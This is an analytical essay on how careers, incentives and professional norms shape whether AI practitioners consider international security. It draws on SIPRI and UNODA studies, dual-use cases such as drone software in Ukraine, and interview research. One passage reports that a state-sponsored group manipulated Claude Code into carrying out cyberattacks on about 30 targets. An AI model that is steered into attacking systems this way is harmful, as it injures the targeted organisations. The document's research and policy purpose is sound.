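# How careers and professional norms affect whether AI practitioners consider international security

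## How AI work can affect international security, and who is placed to notice

An AI practitioner is anyone who researches, builds, releases or manages AI systems, in a company or a university. Most practitioners work on civilian products such as chatbots, medical imaging and programming tools, but some of that work can still affect relations between states. An international security risk is a way an AI system could contribute to armed conflict, weapons development, large cyberattacks or instability between states. "Security" here means peace among countries, and it overlaps with computer security only where an AI system makes large cyberattacks easier.

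Some practitioners treat these risks as part of the job, but many do not. Individual conscience explains some of the difference, but careers and professional norms may explain more. Professional norms are the shared expectations in an occupation about what a competent and decent member does.

### Three causal routes

Analysts used to divide the risks of AI into misuse and accidents. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) added a third category, structure.

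Misuse risk is the risk that someone deliberately uses a system for harm its makers did not intend. In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected suspicious activity involving Claude Code, its tool for writing software. According to Fortune (2025), the company concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated the tool into attempting to infiltrate about 30 targets around the world. The group used the model to carry out the attacks, not just to get advice. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) states that the investigators belonged to a team whose whole job is to look for misuse, though few AI companies of ordinary size have such a team.

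Accidents can happen without a hostile user, either because a system fails in a way its makers did not foresee or because it works as designed but does harm as a side effect. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of a road death that had no international consequences but shows how career concerns can lead to an accident. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed brittle vision software. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

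Arnold and Toner (2021) warned in *AI Accidents* that such failures will do more harm as machine learning comes into use in power plants and weapons platforms. Most civilian products have only a weak link to war. In *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) concede that technical failures will mostly have no immediate effect on peace, but they make an exception for failures that affect information. If chatbots' errors erode trust in public sources, a government facing a paralysing cyberattack will find it harder to calm demands for action against whichever state the public blames.

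Structural risk is the risk that developing or spreading AI harms society or relations between states without anyone intending it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate it with the European railways of 1914. On one prominent reading, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation and helped to widen the war, even though the trains ran as they should. Their main AI example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state's confidence that it could strike back after a first attack. Better data collection and analysis might let one state track another's missiles and submarines, and a state that fears for its deterrent has a reason to escalate first. This example is still hypothetical, but Boulanin and colleagues note a milder case that has already happened. The United States restricted China's access to certain AI chips, and China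 responded with, among other things, a UN General Assembly resolution criticising multilateral export controls.

One person can do much more about misuse and accidents than about structural risk. Denying a tool to a malicious user may prevent a misuse, and a more cautious engineer may prevent an accident, but structural risk changes little when a single person or company behaves better. This makes it a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all held back but each gains by not holding back. The Uber crash falls between an accident and a structural problem, since a more careful engineer in the same job would have felt the same pressure.

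Experts agree that misuse happens but disagree about how bad it will be. For accidents and structural risks, they disagree about both severity and likelihood. Boulanin and colleagues asked a small group of invited experts to rate their concern about types of misuse from 0 to 5. Fourteen of 15 gave a 5 to political uses such as deception and surveillance, and nine of 15 gave a 5 to cyberattacks. Only one of 14 gave a 5 to physical attacks, but nine gave them a 4. The researchers also noticed that people tend to judge risks by what they know. AI researchers worry that models will spread the knowledge needed for biological weapons, while biosecurity specialists respond that an attacker also needs intent, skills and money.

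### Dual use, and two questions that people confuse

Work is dual-use if it is done for peaceful ends but can also serve harmful or military ones. The US Office of Technology Assessment coined the term in the 1990s for technologies that had peaceful uses but were also behind weapons of mass destruction. Charles Ovink of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) gives an example from drug discovery in an essay for ORF, an Indian think tank. In 2022, researchers took a model that predicted toxicity to help chemists avoid it, and adapted the model to design toxic molecules instead. The adapted model generated 40,000 of them in six hours.

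Many technologies can also be used for violence. Boulanin and colleagues give the example of the Toyota pick-up trucks that the terrorist group ISIS favoured. They think AI differs because it reduces the skill an attacker needs and lets a small group operate at a much larger scale. It might also create new ways to do harm, as the toxic molecules suggest.

People discussing dual use often conflate the question of whether to work on a known military contract, such as Google's 2026 contract with the Pentagon, with the question of whether to ask how civilian work could be diverted. A contract has a customer and a signing date, so staff can argue about it, petition against it or resign over it. Diversion usually gives them no such occasion to object. The drone maker DJI has publicly opposed any combat use of its products, but armed forces have flown them on a massive scale in Ukraine. An engineer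 who refuses defence work on principle can still publish navigation code that ends up steering a bomb, while one who works for a defence ministry can take great care over who else gets the code. Ovink argues that diversion is under-discussed because people habitually treat "civilian" technology as a separate domain.

Not every military use is a misuse. Many people would be horrified if terrorists used their software in a drone, but glad if Ukraine did.

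### A drone-swarm algorithm on a public repository

A drone swarm is a group of drones, from a few to possibly thousands, that coordinate through algorithms and local sensors with little human intervention. The US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight: Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023) includes fighting wildfires and detecting crop disease among the possible civilian uses. Boulanin and colleagues consider a university researcher who writes a new algorithm for controlling a swarm and publishes it on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Any army or armed group can then download it.

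The risk of misuse depends on details that the researcher knows better than anyone. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, judge swarming research easier to misuse than research on surgical robots, and a mature software package easier to misuse than a theoretical paper. They describe a common method of scoring such risks, which rates likelihood and severity from 1 to 3 and multiplies the two. Suppose a laboratory rates the severity of a weaponised swarm at 3. A paper containing only equations might be rated 1 for likelihood, for a total of 3. Tested and documented code implementing the same idea might be rated 3, for a total of 9, the maximum, at which the method calls for drastically reducing the risk or avoiding it altogether.

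Several people see the project before the upload. The funder reads the proposal first and could require an assessment of misuse as a condition of the grant. Some funders do, but funders mostly want promising science delivered on time. The supervisor approves the topic and knows the field well enough to guess who else would want the result, but needs papers and further grants to keep the group going. The student writes the code and decides how thoroughly to document it. Good documentation builds the student's reputation by bringing users, citations and job offers, but it also makes the code usable by strangers.

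Large universities often have a review board that could help, but scholars have to approach it themselves. Boulanin and colleagues heard that junior scholars in particular often don't, sometimes even when they have a duty to. Peer reviewers, who see the paper next, get what little credit they earn for judging whether the work is new and correct. The biology and health preprint servers bioRxiv and medRxiv screen submissions for biosecurity and health risks. Righetti and Boulanin found no comparable screening on arXiv, where roboticists post their papers.

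Finally, the employer may hire the student because of the repository and build a product on it. Unlike anyone at the university, the company can see who buys the product and for what purpose, but it makes its money by selling. Small and medium-sized firms told Boulanin and colleagues that dual-use concerns were rarely a top priority. Each person along the way could reasonably assume that one of the others had considered the security risks.

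### Where practitioners learn the norms

An AI career usually starts with a degree in computer science or engineering, often followed by a doctorate. Employers hire based on papers, code and internships. Promotion in a company depends on periodic reviews of what employees have delivered, while in a university it depends heavily on publications and grants.

Practitioners who leave an employer may also feel free to say things they had kept to themselves. Boulanin and colleagues report that many of the people who worked on safety and risk evaluation at OpenAI left after the company launched ChatGPT, over disagreements about how much care it was taking. Non-disparagement clauses, which forbid current or former employees to criticise the company, can keep such people quiet. Whistleblower protection can make it easier for them to speak, because it legally bars punishing someone who reports wrongdoing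 or danger through permitted channels.

Practitioners get few of their beliefs about security from formal teaching. Righetti and Boulanin wrote in IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, that most universities do not teach dual-use risk, although students will probably encounter it later, for instance when checking whether export controls cover their work. Newcomers probably learn more by watching which questions a supervisor raises in a group meeting, what reviewers mark down and what a manager praises after a launch. If security never comes up on those occasions, they conclude that it is not part of the work.

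### Noticing, owning and acting

To address a risk, a practitioner must notice it, then regard it as their own business, then act on it. They can fail at any one of these steps. One student uploads the swarm code without thinking that an army might use it. Another thinks of this but assumes that the supervisor or the export-control office will deal with it. A third feels responsible but uploads the code anyway, because a rival group is about to publish and the thesis is due.

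What helps one of these students may not help the others. A lecture might change what the first student does, but the third would learn nothing new from it. UNODA, which runs a training programme with SIPRI, emphasises noticing how AI work can affect security, arguing that practitioners can reduce misuse early in a system's life.

Practitioners who notice a security risk in their work can act on it without keeping the work entirely secret. Righetti and Boulanin list intermediate options: leaving out problematic details, releasing the work in stages, giving access only to people who identify themselves, or publishing a less capable version. The scientists behind the toxic-molecule experiment published the general logic and withheld the full details.

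The developers of ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot popular with drone hobbyists, got through all three steps. In their code of conduct (ArduPilot, 2018), they pledge not to "knowingly support or facilitate the weaponization" of systems that use the software, and maintainers may reject contributions or ban contributors who break the rules. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases in an operation it called Spider's Web. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) reports that the drones relied on ArduPilot for navigation. 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* reports that the attack destroyed a third of Russia's long-range strategic bombers. Chris Anderson, one of the software's creators, remarked that ArduPilot had started in his basement 18 years earlier.

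In the project's forum thread *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, a user worried about military drones in the Middle East that appeared to use related products. A developer called this regrettable and said the team had voted to stay out of weaponised systems, but could do little beyond refusing to support or advertise them. The pledge covers only the developers' own actions, and because anyone can copy the code, a soldier can download it after their work is done.

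### Why computer science came late to the question

Righetti and Boulanin note that the word "engineer" originally meant a designer of fortifications and weapons. But Boulanin and colleagues trace the norms of civilian AI to computer science, which had no strong history of considering international security outside products for direct military contracts. Life scientists, by contrast, had a long history of contact with arms control experts, and nuclear and biological research is subject to strict rules about who may do what and where.

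Part of the reason may be physical. Only a few well-resourced actors have been able to obtain nuclear and biological weapons, which gave governments something to guard. Code is intangible and changes quickly, which Ovink lists among the reasons its spread is hard to control. Righetti and Boulanin think this makes the danger greater in one respect, because any motivated person can assemble an armed drone from open designs and shop-bought parts.

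Companies began work on responsible AI, which covers the fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and accountability of their systems. Academics and policy bodies promoted responsible innovation, the practice of identifying, weighing and reducing the harms of research or products before release. For a long time, both efforts concentrated on social harms such as algorithmic discrimination and lost jobs, and many people assumed that only military AI raised international security concerns.

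In SIPRI's account, the change came between 2020 and 2025. Generative AI, which produces text, images and code on request, became available to the general public, and many studies of its misuse followed. Prominent researchers signed open letters about global risks, and analysts feared that AI would disrupt the many elections of 2024. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza and the change of government in Washington changed how parts of the industry saw military uses of their work, and OpenAI, Google and Meta were no longer reluctant to take defence contracts. By late 2025, a dozen companies had published safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it does if it finds them. All of these companies treat misuse as a priority.

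Awareness is uneven. In workshops with graduate students and interviews with smaller firms, Boulanin and colleagues found a superficial understanding of the subject, though they call this evidence anecdotal. Awareness also did not lead everyone to favour restraint. Ukraine's success with modified commercial technology made several European governments less worried about the weaponisation of civilian products, and the European Commission has proposed allowing dual-use projects in the research programme that starts in 2028. A practitioner in 2026 is more likely than one in 2019 to know that civilian AI can be used in war, and may also be more willing to approve of that use.

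There are five competing views on why AI practitioners do or do not consider international security. The first is that nobody teaches them to look for the risks, so the risks never occur to them. The second is that promotion and publication reward other things, and people attend to what advances their careers. The third is that security belongs to specialists, and an ordinary engineer is right to leave it to colleagues who know the subject. The fourth is that practitioners see the risks but find it too risky to speak up. The fifth is that defence work is the responsible choice, and engineers who refuse it neglect their country's security.

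## The view that practitioners are not taught to look

The most charitable explanation for practitioners' neglect of security is that they mean well, but nobody has taught them how their work connects to it. SIPRI and UNODA built a joint training programme on this idea. Vincent Boulanin of SIPRI and several co-authors made the same case to engineers in a July 2024 IEEE Spectrum article, *AI missteps could unravel global peace and security*. They argued that many people in civilian AI do not realise their work could threaten peace and security, and that developers need more training.

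Technical people are often unaware of the risks or unsure what they could do about them, according to UNODA's *Doing Innovation Responsibly* (2025). A roboticist may know that soldiers fly hobby drones but not know what a roboticist could do about it or whom to tell. Kerstin Vignard, an analyst at Johns Hopkins University, told a UN meeting in 2024 that many researchers don't know policymakers want their help (UNODA, *Supporting AI practitioners in addressing critical risks*, 2025).

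If ignorance is the problem, training is a fairly uncontroversial remedy. It does not require anyone to accuse engineers of greed or cowardice, or experts to agree first on which risks are worst. Boulanin and colleagues argue that the same habits of identifying, weighing and reducing harm work against misuse, accidents and structural risks, although they concede that people who look for only one kind of risk will miss the others.

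### What SIPRI and UNODA heard

The European Union funded the programme. Between 2022 and 2025, its staff held seven dialogues among governments, academics and companies; two public panels; six closed roundtables with companies; five workshops for graduate students; and four roundtables with professors of science and engineering. More than 200 experts contributed. The November 2025 SIPRI study is based on what people said at these events and on desk research.

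The first student workshop, in Malmö, had 24 participants from 17 countries (UNODA, 2023). Workshops in Tallinn and Lisbon the following year had 18 each, and the Tallinn group included students from China, Iran, India and Lithuania. Each workshop lasted two days and was mainly a training course, so the organisers were judging the knowledge of people they were also teaching.

Many doctoral students said it took a good deal of imagination to see how anyone could use their work to cause harm. Boulanin and colleagues accept that this is partly fair, since much university research is too theoretical to misuse directly. But they also found that students and small firms often did not know arms-control terms such as "diversion", which means a technology going to someone other than the intended recipient or serving some other purpose. A student who does not know the word can still worry about the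 problem, but will find it harder to look up or to raise with an export-control officer. Ovink, in *Responsible Innovation in Artificial Intelligence for Peace and Security*, notes that arms-control specialists, for their part, often lack a technical understanding of recent AI.

Boulanin and colleagues name four universities as exceptions that have tried to make ethics and responsible innovation a normal part of technical degrees: New York University, Delft, Umeå and Tallinn. Three of the four helped to run the programme's events, so there may well be others that the researchers did not come across. Such teaching is hard to add because some governments set the curriculum centrally and many degrees are already full. Most of the supporting material from civil society is in English, and it seldom mentions peace and security except in connection with weapons.

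Small firms described a lack of staff more than a lack of concern. A large American company can hire biologists and chemists to test its models, but the small and medium-sized firms that make up most of Europe's AI industry have little or nothing to spend on this. At an online UN roundtable, their representatives asked for checklists, self-assessments and simple ways to screen customers. These requests are what one would expect from people who are willing to act but lack a method, though firms that accept an invitation to such an event are unlikely to admit a lack of concern there.

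University ethics committees often review only the design of a study, for example whether it could harm participants, as Kolja Brockmann explains in the same UNODA blog series as Ovink. Such a committee would find nothing to object to in an algorithm for steering drones, because the research has no participants. Export-control officers know much more about diversion, since they routinely ask who a customer is and how they plan to use the product. Yet Brockmann reports that these officers often have no contact with the ethics board, and that AI practitioners' training leaves out export controls. A worried student therefore has no reason to know that some universities already employ people who could answer their questions.

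### An engineer's account

Leonard Günzel works on underwater robots. Researchers paint theirs yellow, while the military versions are grey. Günzel overheard a colleague say that once the project was over, the partner could "just paint it grey and sell it to the military". It was a figure of speech, but it made Günzel wonder for the first time what military uses the robot might have, and whether it was an engineer's place to worry about them. By then, Günzel had reached master's level in engineering without taking a compulsory ethics course.

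Fellow students did talk about controversial job offers, and their ready answers were that someone else would build the thing anyway, or that how people used it was not up to the person who built it. Günzel connects these answers to what the sociologist Erin Cech calls a "culture of disengagement". Cech found that engineering students at several American universities became less concerned about public welfare as their degrees went on.

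This goes further than the claim that security is missing from the syllabus. If Cech is right, engineering students also learn, without anyone quite intending it, that questions about society are someone else's responsibility. One extra lecture might not undo that, especially since Günzel cites research finding that engineering students start out biased against ethics courses. Günzel is probably sympathetic to SIPRI's view, since SIPRI thanks Günzel for helping with the project. But the students' stock answers fit that view poorly, because a student who says that someone else will build it has already noticed the problem.

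### Harm that developers can picture

Some evidence comes from outside the programme. For *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues interviewed six people at five companies that develop AI, from a healthcare software firm with fewer than 25 employees to a consultancy with more than 100,000. People mean different things by "ethics", so the interviewers mostly avoided the word and asked practical questions, such as whether the company could trace a design decision back to the person who made it. When asked about ethics directly, all six interviewees said that it was useful to their organisation but that their development practices took no account of it.

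The developers thought of harm mainly as physical harm to people. They often ignored systemic effects, which arise when a technology changes how the people around it behave. For example, self-driving cars may make human drivers nervous and erratic, and the cars may then respond badly to that driving. Some interviewees thought that a purely digital product, such as a tool for analysing business data, could not directly cause harm. The developer of the healthcare system, by contrast, felt personally responsible for the wellbeing of some of its users.

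Much of the harm civilian AI could do to international security is the kind these developers overlooked. A chatbot can weaken trust in public information without directly injuring anyone, and navigation code may injure people only after strangers have copied it, adapted it and put it in a weapon. A developer who asks only whether the product could hurt its user will conclude that both are safe.

Vakkuri and colleagues conclude that developers cannot be expected to do this sort of analysis without training and help, and they suggest that companies might share out the work or hire specialists. But they could not tell whether the developers were unaware of the wider harms or were ignoring them to finish their assigned tasks. SIPRI and UNODA's argument depends on developers being unaware, which six interviews cannot establish. The interviews were also about ethics in general and took place before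 ChatGPT's release, so developers today may well have a broader idea of harm.

### What the drug researchers had not considered

The most persuasive testimony for SIPRI's view comes from *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), in which Fabio Urbina and colleagues describe adapting a toxicity model to design toxic molecules. Urbina worked at a small American company that used machine learning to look for new medicines. A Swiss government laboratory that specialises in protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats asked the company to give a conference talk on how others might misuse such technology. The researchers had never considered the question, even though they had already worked on Ebola and on substances that damage the nervous system, and they described themselves as naive. They ran the experiment to prepare for the talk.

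These people were experts in toxicity, and the step from avoiding harmful molecules to seeking them was short. The invitation presumably changed neither their pay nor their competitors, and the only difference was that someone had asked. Similarly, one overheard remark prompted Günzel to consider a question that had not come up in years of study.

The case gives less support to university courses as the remedy. Günzel observes that degrees close to biology and chemistry often include several compulsory ethics courses, so this blind spot is surprising in drug discovery. General ethics teaching may not lead practitioners to ask how a hostile stranger would use their own model, but an outsider who knows about weapons can raise the question.

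The invitation also had a downside, because it led the researchers to create a new list of dangerous molecules. Training people to look for misuse therefore also has to include teaching them how to handle what they find.

### What the training contains

The slides for the course, UNODA's *Promoting responsible innovation in AI for peace and security*, divide it into three sessions. The first covers the risks, the second who governs AI and how, and the third teaches a method of risk assessment. Early on, students form groups of four or five and spend 15 minutes finding examples of how AI could undermine peace and security. The trainers encourage them to consider people's needs and rights as well as states and armies.

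They then turn to whether someone could misuse the students' own research, what would make that easy or difficult, and whether the risk comes from how the students develop the work or how they release it. The last question is useful because the answers call for different remedies. A researcher may be unable to make a swarm algorithm less useful to an army without also making it less useful to firefighters, but can still decide who receives the code.

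The risk assessment in the third session has three steps. Suppose a student is writing software that recreates the voices of patients who can no longer speak. Boulanin and colleagues describe a real event that shows why assessing such software could matter. Days before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, an AI-generated recording appeared online in which the pro-European candidate seemed to discuss rigging the vote. He denied that it was genuine, but it spread widely, and he lost to a candidate friendlier to Russia. Whether the recording decided the result is still debated.

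The first step is to map what could go wrong. The slides include several techniques for this, such as the fault tree, which starts from the harm and works backwards through everything that has to happen first. For a forged recording to sway an election, the forger needs samples of the candidate's voice, software good enough to imitate it and a way to spread the result. Voters also have to hear the recording before anyone can discredit it. The student cannot influence the voice samples or the timing, but does decide who can get the software.

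In the second step, the student decides whether the risk is tolerable. The student can accept it, reduce it, avoid it by stopping the work, or transfer it to someone better placed to deal with it. According to the slides, acceptance is unlikely where peace and security are at stake. Stopping would leave the patients without a voice, so the student would probably try to reduce or transfer the risk.

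The third step turns that choice into actions. The student might add a hidden signal to every recording that identifies it as artificial, which is a technical fix, or limit the software's spread by supplying it only to clinics. The student could also alert other speech researchers, which the slides call horizontal transfer, or the university and the government, which they call vertical transfer. For example, the student could tell the people who police elections that convincing forgeries are now easy to make.

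This gives a willing student something definite to do and makes clear that handing a problem to someone else is a legitimate answer. It helps a student less if their supervisor insists on the public download.

The workshops also included red-teaming and blue-teaming exercises, in which one side looks for ways to misuse a system and the other looks for ways to prevent that misuse. The Malmö, Tallinn and Lisbon workshops taught 60 students between them, and courses of this size will never reach most practitioners. The *Handbook on Responsible Innovation in AI for International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Ovink and Palayer, 2025) therefore sets out the basic knowledge and methods in a form that lecturers can build into their own courses and practitioners can read on their own.

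### The people who did not apply

The main objection to this view is that the evidence is anecdotal and comes from people who chose to attend training. Students applied online for the November 2024 workshop in Brussels, and UNODA and SIPRI selected participants partly for their motivation. Applicants needed no knowledge of ethics or security. The programme paid travel costs for those who came from elsewhere, and everyone who completed the course received a UN certificate. The organisers also had a reason to find that people needed training, because they were providing it.

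This probably does little to weaken the finding that students know too little. If people keen enough to apply for a two-day course on peace and security lack the basic vocabulary, students who would never apply probably know no more. It is a much bigger problem for the claim that practitioners mean well, because students who consider weapons somebody else's problem do not apply. Ovink reports a "strong appetite" for the work among everyone from states to individual practitioners, but the programme mostly reached people who were already interested enough to take part.

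The SIPRI paper calls its evidence on students and small firms anecdotal and says that mapping what universities teach and practise around the world would hardly be feasible. That is reasonable, but SIPRI could have run a smaller test by asking a random sample of graduate students at a few universities, before any training, how someone might misuse their current project. This would at least have separated students who see no danger from those who see one and carry on.

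There is good reason to believe that universities rarely teach this subject, because professors know what their own departments offer. It is much less certain that the lack of teaching explains why practitioners neglect security, or that courses would change what they do. As well as supporting education, Boulanin and colleagues ask governments to set minimum standards, and they point out that young researchers get no credit toward academic promotion for assessing how others might misuse their work.

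## The view that promotion and publication reward other things

On this view, practitioners neglect security because checking for it takes time and does little for their careers. An engineer may know that strangers could misuse a product and still not spend two weeks looking into it, because that time would come out of work that a manager will count at the next performance review. If the check prevents a disaster, nothing visible happens, and nobody gets promoted for it. This view implies that more training would change little, because trained engineers have the same deadlines as untrained ones.

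Most practitioners have more worthwhile work than they can finish, and they tend to drop whatever nobody is waiting for. The view therefore does not need to assume that they are selfish.

### Launches, metrics and promotion

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) describe in detail how this happens inside companies. They interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI, and spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars. The companies had between about 6,000 and several hundred thousand employees. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, but many declined, some because they had signed non-disclosure agreements. The names below are pseudonyms.

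Most product teams were friendly to the ethics staff. Sam, who had worked at a large technology company, recalled that nobody was antagonistic, but teams would say they had no time because they had to get to launch. Company leaders set launch dates with investors' expectations in mind, and product managers then decided how to spend the time and money they had. A fairness test might need a new dataset, or staff to relabel an old one. If the company had set nothing aside for this, the ethics staff had to persuade the product manager to pay for it from the project's budget. Teams also tended to consult the ethics staff late, often after training the model, when any serious change would delay the launch.

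Companies steered their teams by "North Star" metrics, a few headline numbers such as revenue or monthly users. Managers were likely to judge people by their contribution to those numbers, so promotions depended on it. Dave, who worked on trust and safety, said that quarterly goals get in the way no matter how much people want to do a good job. Early on, someone had told him that it "would have just changed everything" if he could get the chief executive to tie one North Star metric to ethics.

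Ethics staff could rarely produce numbers of their own. James was an intern at a company that made money from user engagement. His job was to look for proof that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than slowing it down, and he never saw any. A team can't count harms that didn't happen the way it can count new users soon after a launch. James also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising. When managers change that often, one who approves a careful check may have moved on before the review where it should count.

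Where no rule requires a check, somebody has to take the risk of asking for one. Sam called it risky to be "very loud about putting more brakes on it". Dave left an earlier employer because he expected to be the one who spotted a problem just before a launch and had to tell everyone to stop. He added that people in this position are often too junior to make such a decision. Even if nobody retaliates, delaying a launch uses up goodwill that the person will need for the next request. Many interviewees thought the pressure was worst for colleagues from marginalised backgrounds.

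Some of Ali and colleagues' findings are more consistent with ignorance than with incentives. They wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms, and six replied. Only one of the six had heard of a responsible AI team at their company, so the other five had not weighed such a team's advice against a deadline.

Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, heard similar complaints from 26 people at eight American companies. One participant's team had no product of its own and had to look for products to work on. The product teams that let ethics staff in often had a personal interest in the subject. With so little authority, the staff learned to argue that a change would satisfy regulators or improve the product. This sometimes worked, but it left out any concern that was neither a legal problem nor a flaw in the product. The staff also found it hard to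 get product teams to act on speculative harms.

Both difficulties are probably worse when the concern is international security. An engineer can report bias in a hiring tool as a defect because it makes the tool worse at its job. But a swarm algorithm that guides an army's drones accurately works well, so an engineer who worries about it has to argue against a good product over something that may never happen.

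### What 161 studies have in common

Two sets of interviews could reflect a few unhappy workplaces, but Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies of people who work on AI in companies. They began with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They included only studies that collected evidence from practitioners, and stopped the search in August 2025. Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 studies, while 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops.

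More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. The complaint appears in papers from both 2019 and 2025, although many companies created specialist roles and routines in between. This is strong evidence that the problem is widespread, but weaker evidence of how much harm it does, because a paper counts whether its interviewees described a ruined project or a minor irritation. Also, many of the interviewees worked on responsible AI, and people in most jobs think their own work deserves more staff.

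Companies assigned software engineers and data scientists to building models first, so few people with the skills to test those models for fairness were available. Product teams set the timetable, which often left time only for a superficial evaluation. Practitioners took on tasks outside their formal roles to fill the gaps, and many studies connect this with burnout. Some said colleagues had chosen other work because it had more resources. If that is common, weak rewards affect who does the checking as well as how much gets done, since people who care about their careers will tend to leave it to others.

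The situation was worse at start-ups. In one study from the review, Crockett and colleagues (2021) found that people in small businesses and start-ups recognised that they should assess their models for bias, but had little room to do so while the company was struggling to survive. Small firms told SIPRI much the same about dual use. Because these people already knew about the problem, they are a better example of weak incentives than of ignorance. The review as a whole does not settle which explanation is better, because more than 120 papers also report a lack of expertise and training.

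### Publish or perish

In universities, papers matter more than launches. Academics call the pressure to keep publishing to get and keep a job "publish or perish". Boulanin and colleagues argue that this pressure makes young scholars prioritize whatever their field already values and discourages them from taking extra care over what they disclose. It also gives them little reason to talk to lawyers or social scientists, who might notice a risk that an engineer would miss. According to Righetti and Boulanin, roboticists have no incentive to assess risks before they upload software or present findings at a conference.

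Some departments may even look down on such work. Günzel, the underwater roboticist, recalls that fellow students treated ethics as a free-time hobby. Günzel also cites Taebi and Kastenberg, who found that engineering departments sometimes regard ethics research as "second-rate academic work". A student who spends a month on a good misuse assessment might therefore look less serious than one who spends it on another experiment.

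Academics also give most of the credit for a result to whoever publishes it first. A two-week delay matters very little if nobody else is working on the problem, but if a rival group is about to publish, the researcher could lose that credit. Researchers who hold back their code also lose credit, since software they decided not to release doesn't go on a CV.

Companies also race each other. Boulanin and colleagues cite reports that ChatGPT's launch led Google and Anthropic, among others, to release their products sooner. This is a collective action problem, so even a manager who values caution has a reason not to wait.

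Published papers are more direct evidence of what researchers do. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examines 54 papers on AI agents that attack computer systems, work with an obvious connection to large cyberattacks. In 57% of the papers, the researchers recognised that others could misuse the work, but they reported concrete countermeasures in only 15%. Researchers who recognised the danger offered general advice on defence much more often than the rest (52% against 9%). They also reported concrete countermeasures more often (23% against 4%), but with so few papers that difference could be chance.

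This is roughly the pattern one would expect if researchers chose the quicker task, since general advice takes an afternoon to write and a working countermeasure may take weeks. There are other explanations. Security researchers often believe that publishing an attack is the best way to help defenders. Also, 43% of the papers came without their code, which some researchers may have withheld as a precaution without saying so.

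Ignorance explains other evidence from publications at least as well as incentives do. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) examines a sample of research on the security of language software. Most papers in the sample do not mention misuse, and none discusses dual use. Some of the researchers asserted that their work carried no inherent risk. They may have seen no reward in discussing misuse, or they may have believed what they wrote.

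### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose a security check takes an engineer 2 weeks and has a 2% chance of averting harm worth 5,000 weeks of work. On average, society gains 0.02 × 5,000 = 100 weeks, which is 50 times the time the check takes. If 0.1% of this benefit returns to the engineer, perhaps as a better reputation, the engineer gains 0.1 week, or half a working day, for 2 weeks of effort, and so skips the check.

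In general, the engineer does the check if

*share × chance × harm + reward + penalty avoided > cost*

The share is the fraction of society's benefit that goes to the engineer. The reward is anything the engineer gets for doing the check, whether or not it averts any harm, and the penalty is whatever the engineer expects to lose by skipping it. In the example, the reward and penalty are both zero, so the engineer's share would have to rise from 0.1% to 2% for the check to break even.

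Conscience can count as part of the reward. An engineer who would give up only a few days to avoid a bad conscience will do a short check but skip one that takes two weeks. This may be why small precautions are common even where nobody else rewards them.

A race to publish increases the time an engineer can expect to lose by doing the check. Suppose the check causes a two-week delay, which brings a 5% chance that a rival publishes first and makes 40 weeks of work worthless. This adds 0.05 × 40 = 2 weeks to the expected loss, raising it from 2 weeks to 4.

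Sometimes the engineer is right to skip the check. If the chance of averting harm were 0.02%, two weeks of work would gain society only one week on average. Much theoretical research may be like this, and a university that demanded a full assessment of every paper would waste a lot of time. But someone has to look at a project for a while to find out whether a full assessment is worthwhile.

### What each remedy would change

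People who hold this view have proposed several remedies, each of which changes a different part of the calculation. The last column shows how large each change would have to be for the check to break even or do slightly better in the invented example, assuming there is no race.

| Remedy | What it changes | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Template | The cost of checking | A check that takes half a day |
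| Promotion credit | The reward | Credit worth 1.9 weeks of work |
| Peer-review requirement | The penalty for skipping | A 10% risk of rejection for a paper worth 20 weeks |
| Funder's condition | The penalty, and also the cost if the grant pays for the time | A 1% risk of losing a grant worth 200 weeks |
| Award | The reward | A 1% chance of a prize worth 190 weeks |

Templates are the least controversial remedy because they reduce work. Deng and colleagues identified four ways in the literature to win support for responsible AI: reducing the effort it takes, and appealing to long-term profit, customer demand or regulation. It helps if the template suits the way people already work. Bogucka and colleagues (2024), whose study is part of the review, designed an impact assessment template with developers and compliance specialists, and users praised it for being practical within existing development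 processes.

But a template has to save a lot of time to change the engineer's mind, and a quicker check may also find fewer problems. If a half-day version catches only a tenth as many, the engineer's expected return falls to 0.01 week, or less than half an hour, so the check still isn't worth half a day. Practitioners in several studies already feared that their assessments were turning into box-ticking.

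Some evidence supports the use of promotion credit. Deng and colleagues report that documenting how a model performs has become part of some practitioners' performance targets, and that this has kept them doing this laborious work. In earlier years, people mostly did it on their own initiative. The finding comes from only a couple of studies, but it concerns a real change in rewards. For security, a company would have to give credit for checking properly whether or not the check found a danger, because most good checks will find nothing. Managers would then need some way to tell a good check from a careless one.

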